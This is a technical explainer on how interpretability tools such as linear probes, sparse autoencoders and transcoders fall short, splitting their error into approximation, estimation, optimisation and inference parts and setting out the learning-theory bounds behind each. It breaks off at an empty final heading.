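# Approximation, estimation and inference error in interpretability methods

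## The three errors and the tools they apply to

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and predicts the next word. Its developers design the training process, but they do not choose the numbers that the layers produce and mostly do not know what those numbers represent. Researchers build tools to interpret them, and the most widely used tools are small fitted models. To fit one, researchers choose its form, collect numbers from inside the language model, and adjust the tool until it fits them.

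A fitted model can be wrong for several reasons. Its form may be too simple for the task, which learning theory calls approximation error. The sample may be too small to identify the best model of that form (estimation error), or the fitting may stop before it is finished (optimisation error). Some interpretability tools add inference error, which comes from a shortcut they use to process each new input. In this literature, "inference" means computing a tool's output for one input, not drawing conclusions from data as in statistics. More data reduces some of these errors but not others, so knowing which one dominates helps in deciding whether a larger training run is worthwhile.

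### Activations and superposition

For each word or word-piece it processes, a layer produces a list of d numbers, which researchers treat as a vector x and call an activation. In Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, d is 4,096. Researchers hope that x carries features, which are properties of the text such as "this is French" or "this is a legal document". In their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report that a single number in x often responds to several unrelated things, which complicates the obvious approach of reading the numbers one by one.

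The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more features than it has dimensions. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as a sum over N features, with N larger than d:

x = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_N w_N

Here wᵢ is the direction for feature i and zᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. Only d directions can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, but far more fit if they can overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, which is tolerable as long as few of the zᵢ are nonzero on any one input. Sharkey and colleagues consider it an open question whether superposition is literally true of language models or only a useful approximation, but most of the tools below assume superposition.

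### The tools

A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a labelled property from an activation. In its usual linear form it computes a probability

p(x) = σ(w·x + b)

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −y log p(x) − (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)), averaged over examples with labels y of 0 or 1. A probe finds only what somebody thought to label.

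A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a dictionary D, a matrix whose m columns are directions, with m usually several times d. An encoder turns each activation into a code z of m numbers, most of them zero, and the dictionary turns the code back into an approximation of the activation:

z = e(x) = ReLU(Wx + c), x̂ = Dz + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column, together with its entry in the code, is a latent. The training loss is the average of

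‖x − x̂‖² + λΩ(z)

where Ω penalises codes with much activity in them and λ sets the price. The original choice for Ω was the sum of the absolute values in z. That penalty has a known side effect, which the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes: training can lower the penalty by accepting some extra reconstruction error, so the active latents come out too small. Later designs control sparsity more directly. JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a latent counts as off. TopK keeps the k largest entries for each input. BatchTopK pools a batch of B inputs and keeps the kB largest entries among them all, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. After training there may be no batch to pool, and a fixed threshold estimated from the training statistics takes over, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out.

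A transcoder has the same two parts but a different target. Where an SAE reconstructs x, a transcoder takes the input x of a layer and predicts the layer's output y, with loss

‖y − (D e(x) + b)‖² + λΩ(e(x))

so that it can stand in for the layer's computation. Its encoder has the harder job, since it must find a sparse code and reproduce what the layer does to x in the same pass.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) descend from sparse coding, an older method that has a dictionary D but no encoder. For each input x, sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem to find the sparse z that brings Dz closest to x. Doing this for millions of inputs takes a lot of computation, so an SAE instead uses an encoder, trained once, to predict z in a single pass. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and they call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap.

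### The classical decomposition

Let E(f) be the expected loss of a prediction rule f over the whole distribution of inputs, which nobody ever observes in full. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare four rules:

- f*, the best rule of any kind
- f°, the best rule inside the family F that the researcher has chosen, such as all linear probes
- fₙ, the rule in F with the lowest average loss on a sample of n examples
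- f̃, the rule that the training run actually returns

The quantity of interest is the excess risk E(f̃) − E(f*). Adding and subtracting E(f°) and E(fₙ) changes nothing in the total and gives

E(f̃) − E(f*) = [E(f°) − E(f*)] + [E(fₙ) − E(f°)] + [E(f̃) − E(fₙ)]

which are, in order, the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors. (Bottou and Bousquet also average over random draws of the sample.) The first two brackets cannot be negative, because f* is the best rule overall and f° the best in its family. The optimisation error carries no such guarantee. fₙ has the lowest loss on the sample, which is not the same as the lowest expected loss, and a run that stops early sometimes lands on a better rule by luck.

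A larger family lowers approximation error but tends to raise estimation error, because more candidates can fit the sample well by chance. More examples lower estimation error and do not change approximation error. Looser optimisation saves computing time but raises optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale when it is limited by the number of examples and large-scale when it is limited by computing time. A probe trained on a few hundred labelled sentences is small-scale in this sense. A dictionary is closer to large-scale, since a researcher who wants more activations can run more text through the model.

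A linear probe has approximation error when the boundary between "concept present" and "concept absent" is not linear in the activations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a concept can be encoded linearly and still not be linearly decodable. Superposition compresses a high-dimensional feature space into a lower-dimensional activation space, and a boundary that is flat in the first can become curved in the second. More labels don't remove this error, because a linear probe can only represent a flat boundary.

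A dictionary can have estimation error because a feature never occurs in its training set. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) note in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that if a feature occurs with probability p and the U training activations were independent, the feature would be missing with probability (1 − p)^U. For a one-in-a-million feature and a million activations, that is about 37 per cent. Training on the same activations again may reduce optimisation error, but it cannot supply the missing feature. Real activations are correlated, so the formula is only a guide. It still explains why Koriagin and colleagues count unique activations separately from total training steps, and why their fitted law has separate terms for dictionary size and effective data.

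### Extending it to a dictionary with an encoder

An SAE consists of two learned things, and the classical split treats them as one. To separate them, write the risk of a dictionary D paired with an encoder e as

R(D, e) = average of ‖x − D e(x)‖² over the distribution of activations

and allow every code at most k active latents. (With a penalty in place of a limit, add λΩ to the risk; the argument is unchanged.) For any given dictionary, let e* be the ideal encoder, the one that returns the best allowed code for every single input. Let D° be the dictionary of m latents with the lowest risk under ideal encoding, and let D̂ and ê be the dictionary and encoder that training returns. Adding and subtracting R(D°, e*) and R(D̂, e*) gives

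R(D̂, ê) = R(D°, e*) + [R(D̂, e*) − R(D°, e*)] + [R(D̂, ê) − R(D̂, e*)]

R(D°, e*) is the approximation error, the loss that remains with the best dictionary of this size and sparsity. There is no f* to subtract because a perfect copy of x would have zero loss. The first bracket is the dictionary-learning error, the extra loss from using D̂ instead of D°. The second bracket is the inference error.

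None of the three errors can be negative. The approximation error is an average of squares. The estimation error is at least zero because D° minimises R(D, e*), so D̂ cannot have a lower value. The inference error is at least zero because e* returns the best allowed code for each x, so ê can at most match it on every input, and therefore on average. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) defines the amortisation gap the same way, as the encoder's loss on an input minus the lowest loss any code could reach with the same dictionary. The inference error can be negative if the encoder and the solver have different sparsity limits. For example, a BatchTopK encoder with an average of 32 latents may use 50 on a hard input, and a solver limited to 32 on every input can then have a higher loss.

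The dictionary-learning error combines estimation error, optimisation error and a bias that comes from the encoder's form, so it need not vanish with enough data. The bias arises because training minimises the joint loss of a dictionary and a one-pass encoder, rather than R(D, e*). The dictionary that best suits such an encoder may differ from D° however much data there is. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) reports a similar effect in variational autoencoders, which are generative models with amortised encoders, where the learned model adapts to the limits of its inference method.

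### The two halves of the inference error

An example with two dictionary directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), shows where the inference error comes from. The activation equals the first direction. An encoder that uses the dictionary directions as its weights, as TopK SAEs do at the start of training, computes the activation's overlap with each direction and gets 1 and 0.6. ReLU keeps both, so the second latent is active even though its feature is absent. The reconstruction is (1.36, 0.48), with a squared error of 0.36. Matching pursuit, an iterative solver, picks the direction with the largest overlap and subtracts its contribution from the activation. This leaves a remainder of zero, so the solver stops with the code (1, 0) and no error.

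Training can improve on those encoder weights, and with two directions in a plane it could remove the interference completely. Once directions outnumber dimensions the trouble runs deeper: O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-pass encoder of the SAE kind must leave some gap, even where perfect recovery is possible in principle. That suggests dividing the inference error again. Let e° be the best encoder of the given form for the dictionary D̂. Then

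R(D̂, ê) − R(D̂, e*) = [R(D̂, e°) − R(D̂, e*)] + [R(D̂, ê) − R(D̂, e°)]

The first bracket is the error that would remain even with the best encoder of that form, so more data cannot reduce it. The second is the extra error from this encoder falling short of the best one, which more data or better training can reduce. Mencattini and colleagues likewise say that the gap closes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

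Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, study networks that make predictions from tables of data in a single pass. They split the amortisation error itself into approximation, estimation and optimisation parts, and expect only the estimation part to fall reliably with more training data. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018), again on variational autoencoders, argues that an encoder family widens the amortisation gap if it is too weak and overfits the training set if it is too expressive.

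The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. Each is the percentage of the activations' variance that a reconstruction leaves unexplained.

| Dictionary | Codes from | Variance left (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, D° | ideal encoder, e* | 20 |
| Learned, D̂ | ideal encoder, e* | 26 |
| Learned, D̂ | best one-pass encoder, e° | 31 |
| Learned, D̂ | learned encoder, ê | 35 |

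The approximation error is 20 points, the dictionary-learning error is 6 and the inference error is 9. The encoder's form accounts for 5 points of the inference error, and incomplete learning accounts for the other 4. More data can reduce the dictionary-learning error, though perhaps not all of it, and the 4 points from incomplete learning. Reducing the other 25 points requires a larger dictionary, more active latents or a different encoder.

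In practice nobody has e*, because finding the best k latents out of tens of thousands would mean searching too many combinations. Researchers use approximate solvers instead. Matching pursuit greedily adds one latent at a time. FISTA replaces the limit on the number of active latents with a penalty on their total size, then adjusts the code in small steps until it stops changing. An approximate solver leaves at least as much error as e* would, so the measured inference error, which is the learned encoder's risk minus the solver's, is a lower bound on the true one. Suppose the solver in the invented example got down to 28 instead of 26. The inference error would appear to be 7, and the other 2 points would be counted as dictionary-learning error. If the solver does worse than the learned encoder, the measured inference error is negative.

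*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy solver, in a setting where both choose their active latents by nearly the same procedure. Their choices overlap by about 82 per cent, and the solver lowers the relative error by 0.024, mostly by recomputing the strength of each chosen latent. A solver that searched more thoroughly for a better set of latents might lower the error further.

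No single published work appears to state this three-part split for interpretability tools. The closest is *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies that treats the representation, the allocation of sparsity, the coverage of the training data and the encoding step as separable bottlenecks, but gives no equation. The equation above combines excess risk from learning theory, the amortisation gap from work on variational autoencoders and, from sparse coding, the distinction between learning a dictionary and computing codes. Some terms have different meanings in these literatures. In the 2018 work on variational autoencoders, for example, "approximation gap" refers to a limit of the inference method, which would fall under inference error in the split above.

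### Reconstruction and recovery

Every term so far measures how well Dz matches x. But most people who train a dictionary want to recover the features that the language model uses, and a low reconstruction error does not guarantee this.

Feature absorption shows why. Suppose a model has one feature for "begins with e" and another for "elephant", and both are present whenever the word "elephant" appears. A faithful dictionary has a latent for each feature and uses both on that word. An alternative dictionary has a latent for "begins with e, except elephant" and an "elephant" latent whose direction is the sum of the two true ones. It reconstructs every input equally well but uses only one latent on "elephant", so any objective that rewards sparsity scores it higher. Its "begins with e" latent does not activate on "elephant", even though the word begins with e. More data would not help, because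 the objective ranks the distorted dictionary first. D° is therefore itself wrong about the features, though its approximation error may be very small.

A dictionary can always reduce its error by growing larger and sparser, but Sharkey and colleagues observe that this ends with one latent per data point, which explains nothing. Better encoding does not show that a dictionary has found the intended features either, because an ideal sparse code is ideal only for its dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that when a method narrows the amortisation gap, its closer match to the reference codes does not establish that those codes are the intended features.

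A direction can track a real property and still play no part in the model's computation. Probes are especially open to this objection because they detect correlations. Intervening on the model is a stronger test, but it can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, from Makelov and others, in which researchers edited an activation along one direction and the model's answer changed as they had hoped. The direction combined a part that correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output and a part that could change the output but was normally inactive. The edit had therefore changed the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

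### Errors outside the split

None of the error terms measures non-identifiability. If x = Az, then x = (AM)(M⁻¹z) for any invertible matrix M, so a different dictionary with different codes produces the same activations. Requiring sparse codes rules out most of these alternatives but not necessarily all. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separate two levels of the problem: whether an activation determines its code once the dictionary is known, and whether the activations determine the dictionary at all. When two different dictionaries both achieve the lowest risk, each has a dictionary-learning error of zero, so the decomposition does not reveal that they differ.

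This is why a theorem in Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, requires four conditions to guarantee that an SAE trained on part of the data learns the same features as one trained on all of it. Both runs must share an objective, the loss on the sample must converge to the expected loss, training must approach the optimum, and all optimal solutions must contain the same features up to reordering. The second condition corresponds to estimation error and the third to optimisation error. The fourth has no counterpart in the decomposition, and no amount of data can make it hold if the objective does not.

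The other is a shift between training and deployment. R averages over one fixed distribution of activations, but a tool may be used on another. Sharkey and colleagues cite the finding that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack good latents for a model's refusal of harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have them. A shift can also increase the inference error by itself. The encoder is fitted to the combinations of features that occurred together in training and can fail on new ones. A solver that starts from scratch on each input avoids this problem, though it still depends on the dictionary. When Hülskamp and colleagues work out the deployment error of their tabular models, they put the effects of shift in separate terms, some of which can be positive or negative.

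### The measures

Explained variance (EV) is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

EV = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. One minus EV is the fraction of variance unexplained. EV reports the total of all three errors and cannot separate them. L0 is the number of latents active on one input, usually averaged over many; in TopK designs it goes by k. The two belong together, because a tool with more active latents has more to reconstruct with. Koriagin and colleagues report an EV of 0.68 for a TopK SAE with 32 active latents and 0.76 for a JumpReLU SAE of the same width with about 100, and they decline to rank the two designs on that basis.

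The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures recovery by comparing learned features with known true ones. An algorithm pairs each learned feature with one true feature to maximize the total correlation. MCC is the average absolute correlation over the pairs, so 1 means perfect recovery. O'Neill and colleagues compute it once on the codes, to judge the encoder, and once on the directions, to judge the dictionary. The true features of a language model are unknown, so *Beyond SAEs* (2026) computes MCC between dictionaries from runs with different random seeds. A high value then shows that the runs agree, but they may agree on the wrong features.

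SAEBench, a benchmark suite from 2025, collects tests of what people do with a dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues use eight of them:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much of the model's next-word prediction survives when reconstructions replace its activations; the baseline replaces them with zeros |
| Sparse probing | How well a few latents, often just one, predict a labelled concept |
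| Feature absorption | How often other latents take over part of a concept that its main latent should carry |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's written description of a latent predicts when the latent is active on new text |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted correlation from a classifier and keeps the intended signal |
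| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the latents for one class affects that class and leaves the others alone |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one attribute of an entity and preserves its unrelated attributes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject without harming performance elsewhere |

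## What learning theory proves about each error

Some theorems bound how fast an error falls as the sample grows, while others show that an error remains no matter how much data there is. Both kinds exist for probes and for dictionaries. Many come from statistics and signal processing and are older than sparse autoencoders.

### Learning a dictionary from a finite sample

A dictionary that fits its training activations may do worse on new ones. *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein, 2010) bounds the difference. It assumes that the activations and the m dictionary directions all have length 1, and that the n training activations are independent draws from one distribution. Each activation gets the best code whose entries have absolute values summing to at most λ. This is the ideal encoder e* of the previous section, so there is no inference error.

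Write h_D(x) for the length of x − Dz under the best allowed code z. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), every dictionary D satisfies

average of h_D over the distribution ≤ average of h_D over the sample + √(d·m·ln(4λ√n) / 2n) + √(t / 2n) + √(4 / n)

The last two terms are tiny for large n. The gap is therefore of the order of √(dm/n), with a logarithmic factor.

The proof is a counting argument. There are infinitely many dictionaries, but each is within ε of one on a finite list of about (4/ε)^(dm) dictionaries. Two dictionaries within ε of each other give reconstructions within λε of each other from the same code, so their losses are nearly equal too. For any single dictionary on the list, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample average lies far from the true average. Making this hold for the whole list at once brings the logarithm of the list's length into the bound,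 which is the source of the product dm.

The guarantee covers all dictionaries at once, so it applies to whichever one training returns. This is useful because no known algorithm finds the best dictionary for a given sample. If training did find it, the bound would also limit the estimation error. The learned dictionary's true loss exceeds its sample loss by at most the gap, its sample loss would be no higher than that of D°, and the sample loss of D° is close to the true loss of D°.

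Vainsencher and colleagues extend the bound to codes with at most k active latents, but only for dictionaries that are close to orthogonal. The overlaps between any direction and any k − 1 others must add up to less than 1. Even random directions can fail this condition. With 32,768 of them in 4,096 dimensions and k = 32, the 31 largest overlaps of a typical direction add up to about 1.7. The version of the bound with λ doesn't require this condition.

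A dictionary of realistic size might have d = 4,096 and m = 32,768, and be trained on n = 1.28 billion activations. It has about 134 million entries, so dm/n is 0.105 and the square root of dm/n is 0.32. With the constants and the logarithm included, and with λ = 6 (roughly what 32 near-orthogonal latents need to build a vector of length 1), the bound on the gap is about 0.85. An empty code has an error of 1, so the bound is nearly useless as a numerical guarantee. In scaling curves fitted to real training runs, finite data adds only about 0.015 of the variance to the error. The bound is on the unsquared error, but at typical losses this changes the comparison little.

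The bound is loose because it has to hold for every distribution of activations on the unit sphere, including the most awkward ones. Its form is more informative than its value:

- Estimation error goes to zero, so any floor that persists with unlimited data must have another cause.
- The data requirement grows in proportion to the number of latents. A dictionary twice as wide needs twice the activations for the same guarantee.
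- The permitted activity λ enters only through a logarithm, so allowing denser codes costs little extra data.

Taken literally, the simplified bound would require about 600 billion activations to reach 0.015. Real runs reach it with far fewer, which suggests that language-model activations are much easier to learn from than the worst case.

Vainsencher and colleagues also prove a bound with a faster rate, of order dm/n up to a logarithmic factor, but it multiplies the sample loss by a constant above 1. The bound's constants include 480 squared, so at these sizes it is numerically even weaker. Lower bounds for k-means clustering (the case of one active latent) show that, without that multiplication, 1/√n is the best rate one can guarantee in general.

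### When somebody reads the codes

Most users of a dictionary look at the codes, but a good reconstruction does not ensure that the codes are stable. If two latents point in nearly the same direction, slightly rotating the dictionary can move all the activity from one to the other while barely changing the reconstruction.

Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, bound the gap between training loss and true loss when a dictionary and a linear predictor are trained together to predict a label. The predictor receives the best code for each input under a sparsity penalty λ. The encoder is therefore a solver whose behaviour depends on the learned dictionary, whereas an SAE encodes each input in one pass. The bound is of order √(dm/n) up to logarithms, plus terms that shrink like 1/n.

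This requires two further assumptions. First, any s dictionary directions must be far from linearly dependent, where s is the largest number of active latents and μ measures how far. Second, at least m − s latents must be clearly inactive, meaning their overlap with the unexplained part of the activation is below λ by a margin τ. Under these assumptions, Mehta and Gray show that if the dictionary changes by ε ≤ τ²λ/43, the code changes by at most 3ε√s/(λμ). This bound lets them count dictionaries as before.

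One can check both conditions on a trained dictionary and its sample. Large SAEs may well do badly on them because they often contain several latents with similar directions for variants of one concept. These near-duplicates make μ small, so the guarantee is weakest for the latents that are hardest to tell apart.

The nearest results for learned encoders concern deep unfolding, which turns the steps of an iterative solver into network layers and trains their parameters. The review *Deep Unfolding* (2025) reports an estimation error that falls as 1/n for such networks, with smaller bounds than for ordinary ReLU networks, though the advantage shrinks as the sample grows.

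### How much data a linear probe needs

The theory of probes is more precise. Suppose the labels really do follow a logistic model, and let L(ŵ) − L(w*) be the expected log loss of the fitted probe minus that of the best probe. As *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) recalls, classical statistics shows that for fixed d and growing n

2n · (L(ŵ) − L(w*)) → χ²(d)

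where χ²(d) is the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Its mean is d, so the excess loss is about d/2n. With d = 4,096 and 200,000 labelled examples this gives 0.01, against a log loss of 0.69 for guessing at random.

Few labelled datasets are that large, and the formula becomes unreliable with fewer examples. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) cites earlier work in which the chi-squared limit for likelihood-ratio tests holds if d^1.5/n goes to zero. For d = 4,096, d^1.5 is about 262,000.

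At small n the problem becomes qualitative. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often a linear rule can reproduce arbitrary labels. For n points in general position and labels chosen by coin flips, the probability that some hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes is

2^(1−n) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This equals 1 when n is at most d, and exactly one half when n = 2d. The drop around 2d is steep. For d = 4,096, perfect separation of random labels is almost certain with 7,500 examples and almost impossible with 9,000. (A bias term adds one to d.)

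A probe on 4,096 dimensions can reach 100 per cent training accuracy on 5,000 sentences whose labels mean nothing, so only held-out examples can show whether the concept is there. When the data are separable, an unregularised probe also has no best fit, because scaling up w keeps lowering the loss. *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* (2026) recounts how Candès and Sur extended Cover's threshold to labels that carry a signal. For Gaussian inputs there is again a sharp transition in d/n, and a stronger signal can only raise the number of examples needed for a finite fit. Penalising the size of w restores a finite solution but adds some bias.

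All of this is estimation error and goes away with more labels.

### Linearly represented and linearly accessible

A linear probe's approximation error remains even with unlimited labels. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two claims that interpretability researchers have often treated as one. Features are linearly represented if the activation x is a sum of feature directions weighted by the features' strengths (x = Az). They are linearly accessible if each feature i also has a fixed probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·x is within ε of the true strength zᵢ on every input.

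The two directions used earlier, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), are both represented and accessible. The probe vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) read them without error because each is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. Neither probe vector equals the direction it reads, and Garg and colleagues show that in high dimensions the two can be almost orthogonal. This is relevant to whether an SAE's encoder or decoder weights are the "true" feature. The decoder direction describes what the feature adds to the activation, and the encoder direction detects the feature.

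When features outnumber dimensions, the probe vectors can no longer cancel every overlap. How many dimensions are then enough depends on the method of decoding. Let there be N features, of which at most k are active on any input:

- With nonlinear decoding, on the order of k log(N/k) dimensions suffice. This is the classical result of compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers sparse signals from few measurements.
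- With linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(N/k) dimensions are necessary, and that k² log N suffice.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million features with 100 active at once. Nonlinear recovery then takes about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, and a hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two. These figures come from setting the unknown constants to 1, so they indicate only scale. They also depend heavily on k, the number of features active at once, and nobody knows the right k for a language model. With k = 20, the linear figure falls to about 1,400.

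The k² comes from interference. The reading bᵢ·x includes the overlap of bᵢ with every other active feature. In the worst case, k overlaps all have the same sign and add up, so each must be smaller than ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so getting a typical overlap below ε/k takes on the order of k²/ε² dimensions. Getting every pair below that bound takes an extra factor of log N.

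Garg and colleagues show that no other arrangement does much better by considering the N × N matrix of all overlaps between probe vectors and feature directions, which has rank at most d. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, every sizeable group of features contains a pair that interferes. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that some feature interferes with at least 2k others. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input with those k features active produces an error above ε.

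Garg and colleagues prove that, for features that are either on or off, the same lower bound holds for any probe that applies a threshold or an increasing activation function to a linear reading. Adding a bias and a ReLU therefore does not avoid the bound, which also applies to the encoders of ordinary SAEs. The resulting error is approximation error for a probe, and for an SAE it is the part of the inference error that comes from the encoder's form.

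### Typical inputs are easier than the worst case

An input built to make k overlaps line up may never occur in real text. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks what happens with random feature directions and a set of active features fixed in advance. The overlaps then partly cancel. Their sum grows like √k instead of k, and on the order of k log N dimensions are enough. Without noise, the condition for all readings to be within ε with probability 1 − δ is

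d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2N/δ)

The size of this improvement depends on the constants. For a million features, 100 of them active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. The inequality behind it is conservative, so a direct estimate is more useful. In 4,096 dimensions, with 100 features active at strength 1, the interference on a given reading has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or 0.16. About 700 of the million inactive features would then read above 0.5, compared with 100 features that are active. With 20 active features, the standard deviation is 0.07, and almost no inactive features would read above 0.5.

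Linear readout is therefore adequate when few features are active at once, but it quickly gets worse as the number of active features, k, rises. Real features are also not random. In Vompa's example, "Christmas" and "December" occur together and may have similar directions, so their interference helps the readout. The same interference causes an error on an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July".

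*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) cautions that a layer could hold exponentially many features, as log(N/k) suggests, only if k stays fixed as N grows. If each feature is active on a fixed share of inputs, k grows with N, and the number of recoverable features is only proportional to d.

### The amortisation-gap theorem

O'Neill and colleagues prove a related limit, that an SAE encoder consisting of one linear map followed by ReLU has a non-zero amortisation gap. The theorem assumes N features with at most K active, where K is at least 2, and a projection into d dimensions with K log(N/K) ≤ d < N. It also assumes that the projection roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors (the restricted isometry property), so that a solver could recover every code.

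If the encoder receives N inputs, each containing a single feature at strength 1, the values before ReLU form an N × N matrix with one row per input and one column per latent. Each row is a linear function of d numbers, so the matrix has rank at most d.

The codes are correct only if the diagonal entries equal 1. The other entries may be zero or negative, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. For example, three directions at 120 degrees in a plane give a rank-2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. A ReLU encoder recovers the three directions exactly as long as they occur one at a time.

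When features 1 and 2 are both active, the values before ReLU are the sum of rows 1 and 2, and latent 1 must still equal 1. Latent 1's entry in row 2 must therefore be exactly zero. The same holds for every pair, so all entries off the diagonal are zero and the matrix has rank N. But its rank is at most d, which is smaller than N, so no such encoder exists.

In the 120-degree example, the encoder outputs 0.5 for both features when both have strength 1. It activates the right latents but at the wrong strengths, which leaves a squared error of 0.25. A solver restricted to non-negative codes recovers the strengths exactly. The argument assumes only that active latents pass on their values unchanged, so it also applies to JumpReLU and TopK encoders.

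As O'Neill et al. state, the theorem covers only exact recovery of all K-sparse signals. Earlier papers on shallow autoencoders by Rangamani et al. and Nguyen et al. prove that a ReLU encoder can recover most codes with high probability if its weights start close to the true dictionary and the codes come from a suitable random distribution. These results are compatible with the theorem because an encoder can be right within a tolerance on most inputs and still fail on some. The rank argument does not apply to encoders with several layers or repeated refinement steps.

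More importantly for practice, the theorem doesn't establish the size of the gap, which could be negligible for the inputs a language model produces. Theory alone cannot determine that size, but O'Neill and colleagues measure it in experiments with known features.

### Wrong dictionaries with low loss

The results so far assume a given dictionary or bound its loss. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) ask whether minimising that loss recovers the true features. They treat SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders (which learn one set of latents for several layers) as cases of a single optimisation problem.

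The main simplifying assumption is that features are so rare that they nearly always occur alone. The loss is then approximately a sum over features, with one term for how well the tool maps each feature's input direction to its output direction. This sum is zero exactly when the tool maps every feature's direction correctly. If there are more latents than features, many solutions achieve this. A tool can spread one feature over several latents whose directions add up correctly, and can reach zero loss even if no latent matches a true feature. The error decomposition leaves out this non-identifiability.

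Two qualifications apply. First, the simplified loss measures only reconstruction, so it does not favour solutions with one latent per feature. A sparsity penalty or a small k would rule out some of the bad solutions. Second, the approximation requires each feature to be active on at most 1/N of inputs, so an input has at most one active feature on average, whereas practical dictionaries often use 32 or more.

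Tang and colleagues also show that training can get stuck. Take two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and two latents. Latent 1 responds to both features and outputs (0.5, 0.5), while latent 2 is dead (it never activates). The total loss is 1, although 0 is possible. As long as the same latents stay active, changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss. Tang and colleagues call such a point a partial minimum. They prove that if an encoder can divide the features among latents so that some latent responds to several features, then a partial minimum with that division exists.

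This is optimisation error, and more data of the same kind does not address it. It is less clear how often it happens. Training changes the encoder and decoder together, so it can escape some partial minima where changing only one of them would not lower the loss. Tang and colleagues show that resetting dead latents towards poorly reconstructed directions works in practice. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 131,072 latents, a run that did this after 5,000 training steps finished with a lower loss than one without resets.

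The Linear Representation Bench is a synthetic dataset for testing recovery directly, with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is absent at least 99 per cent of the time, and each tool has 16,000 latents. A true feature counts as recovered if its overlap with some latent's direction is above 0.95. The same paper also tests feature anchoring, a remedy for non-identifiability that adds a penalty to hold some latents close to feature directions already known. With anchoring, the score covers only the remaining features.

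| Tool | Recovered | Recovered with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 84.90% | 87.63% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 84.80% | 89.38% |
| Crosscoder | 56.42% | 57.71% |
| Transcoder | 23.60% | 25.05% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0% |
| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0% |

The differences between tools are far larger than the effect of anchoring. TopK SAEs recover most features without any anchors, so their training usually does not find the bad solutions that the theory permits. The ReLU SAE's best matches have an average overlap of 0.21, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. The theory covers both designs, so it does not explain this difference, which may be due to poor tuning. The benchmark also averages up to ten active features per input, more than the theorems allow.

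Anchoring had a bigger effect on real image data. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space, and used the average embedding of each ImageNet class as a stand-in for a true feature. With 30 anchors, recovery by a TopK SAE rose from 0 to 24.13 per cent. Some of that gain may come from what the class averages have in common, which the SAE would learn directly from the anchors. Anchoring also needs labels, which removes part of the appeal of an unsupervised tool.

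### What the best dictionary contains

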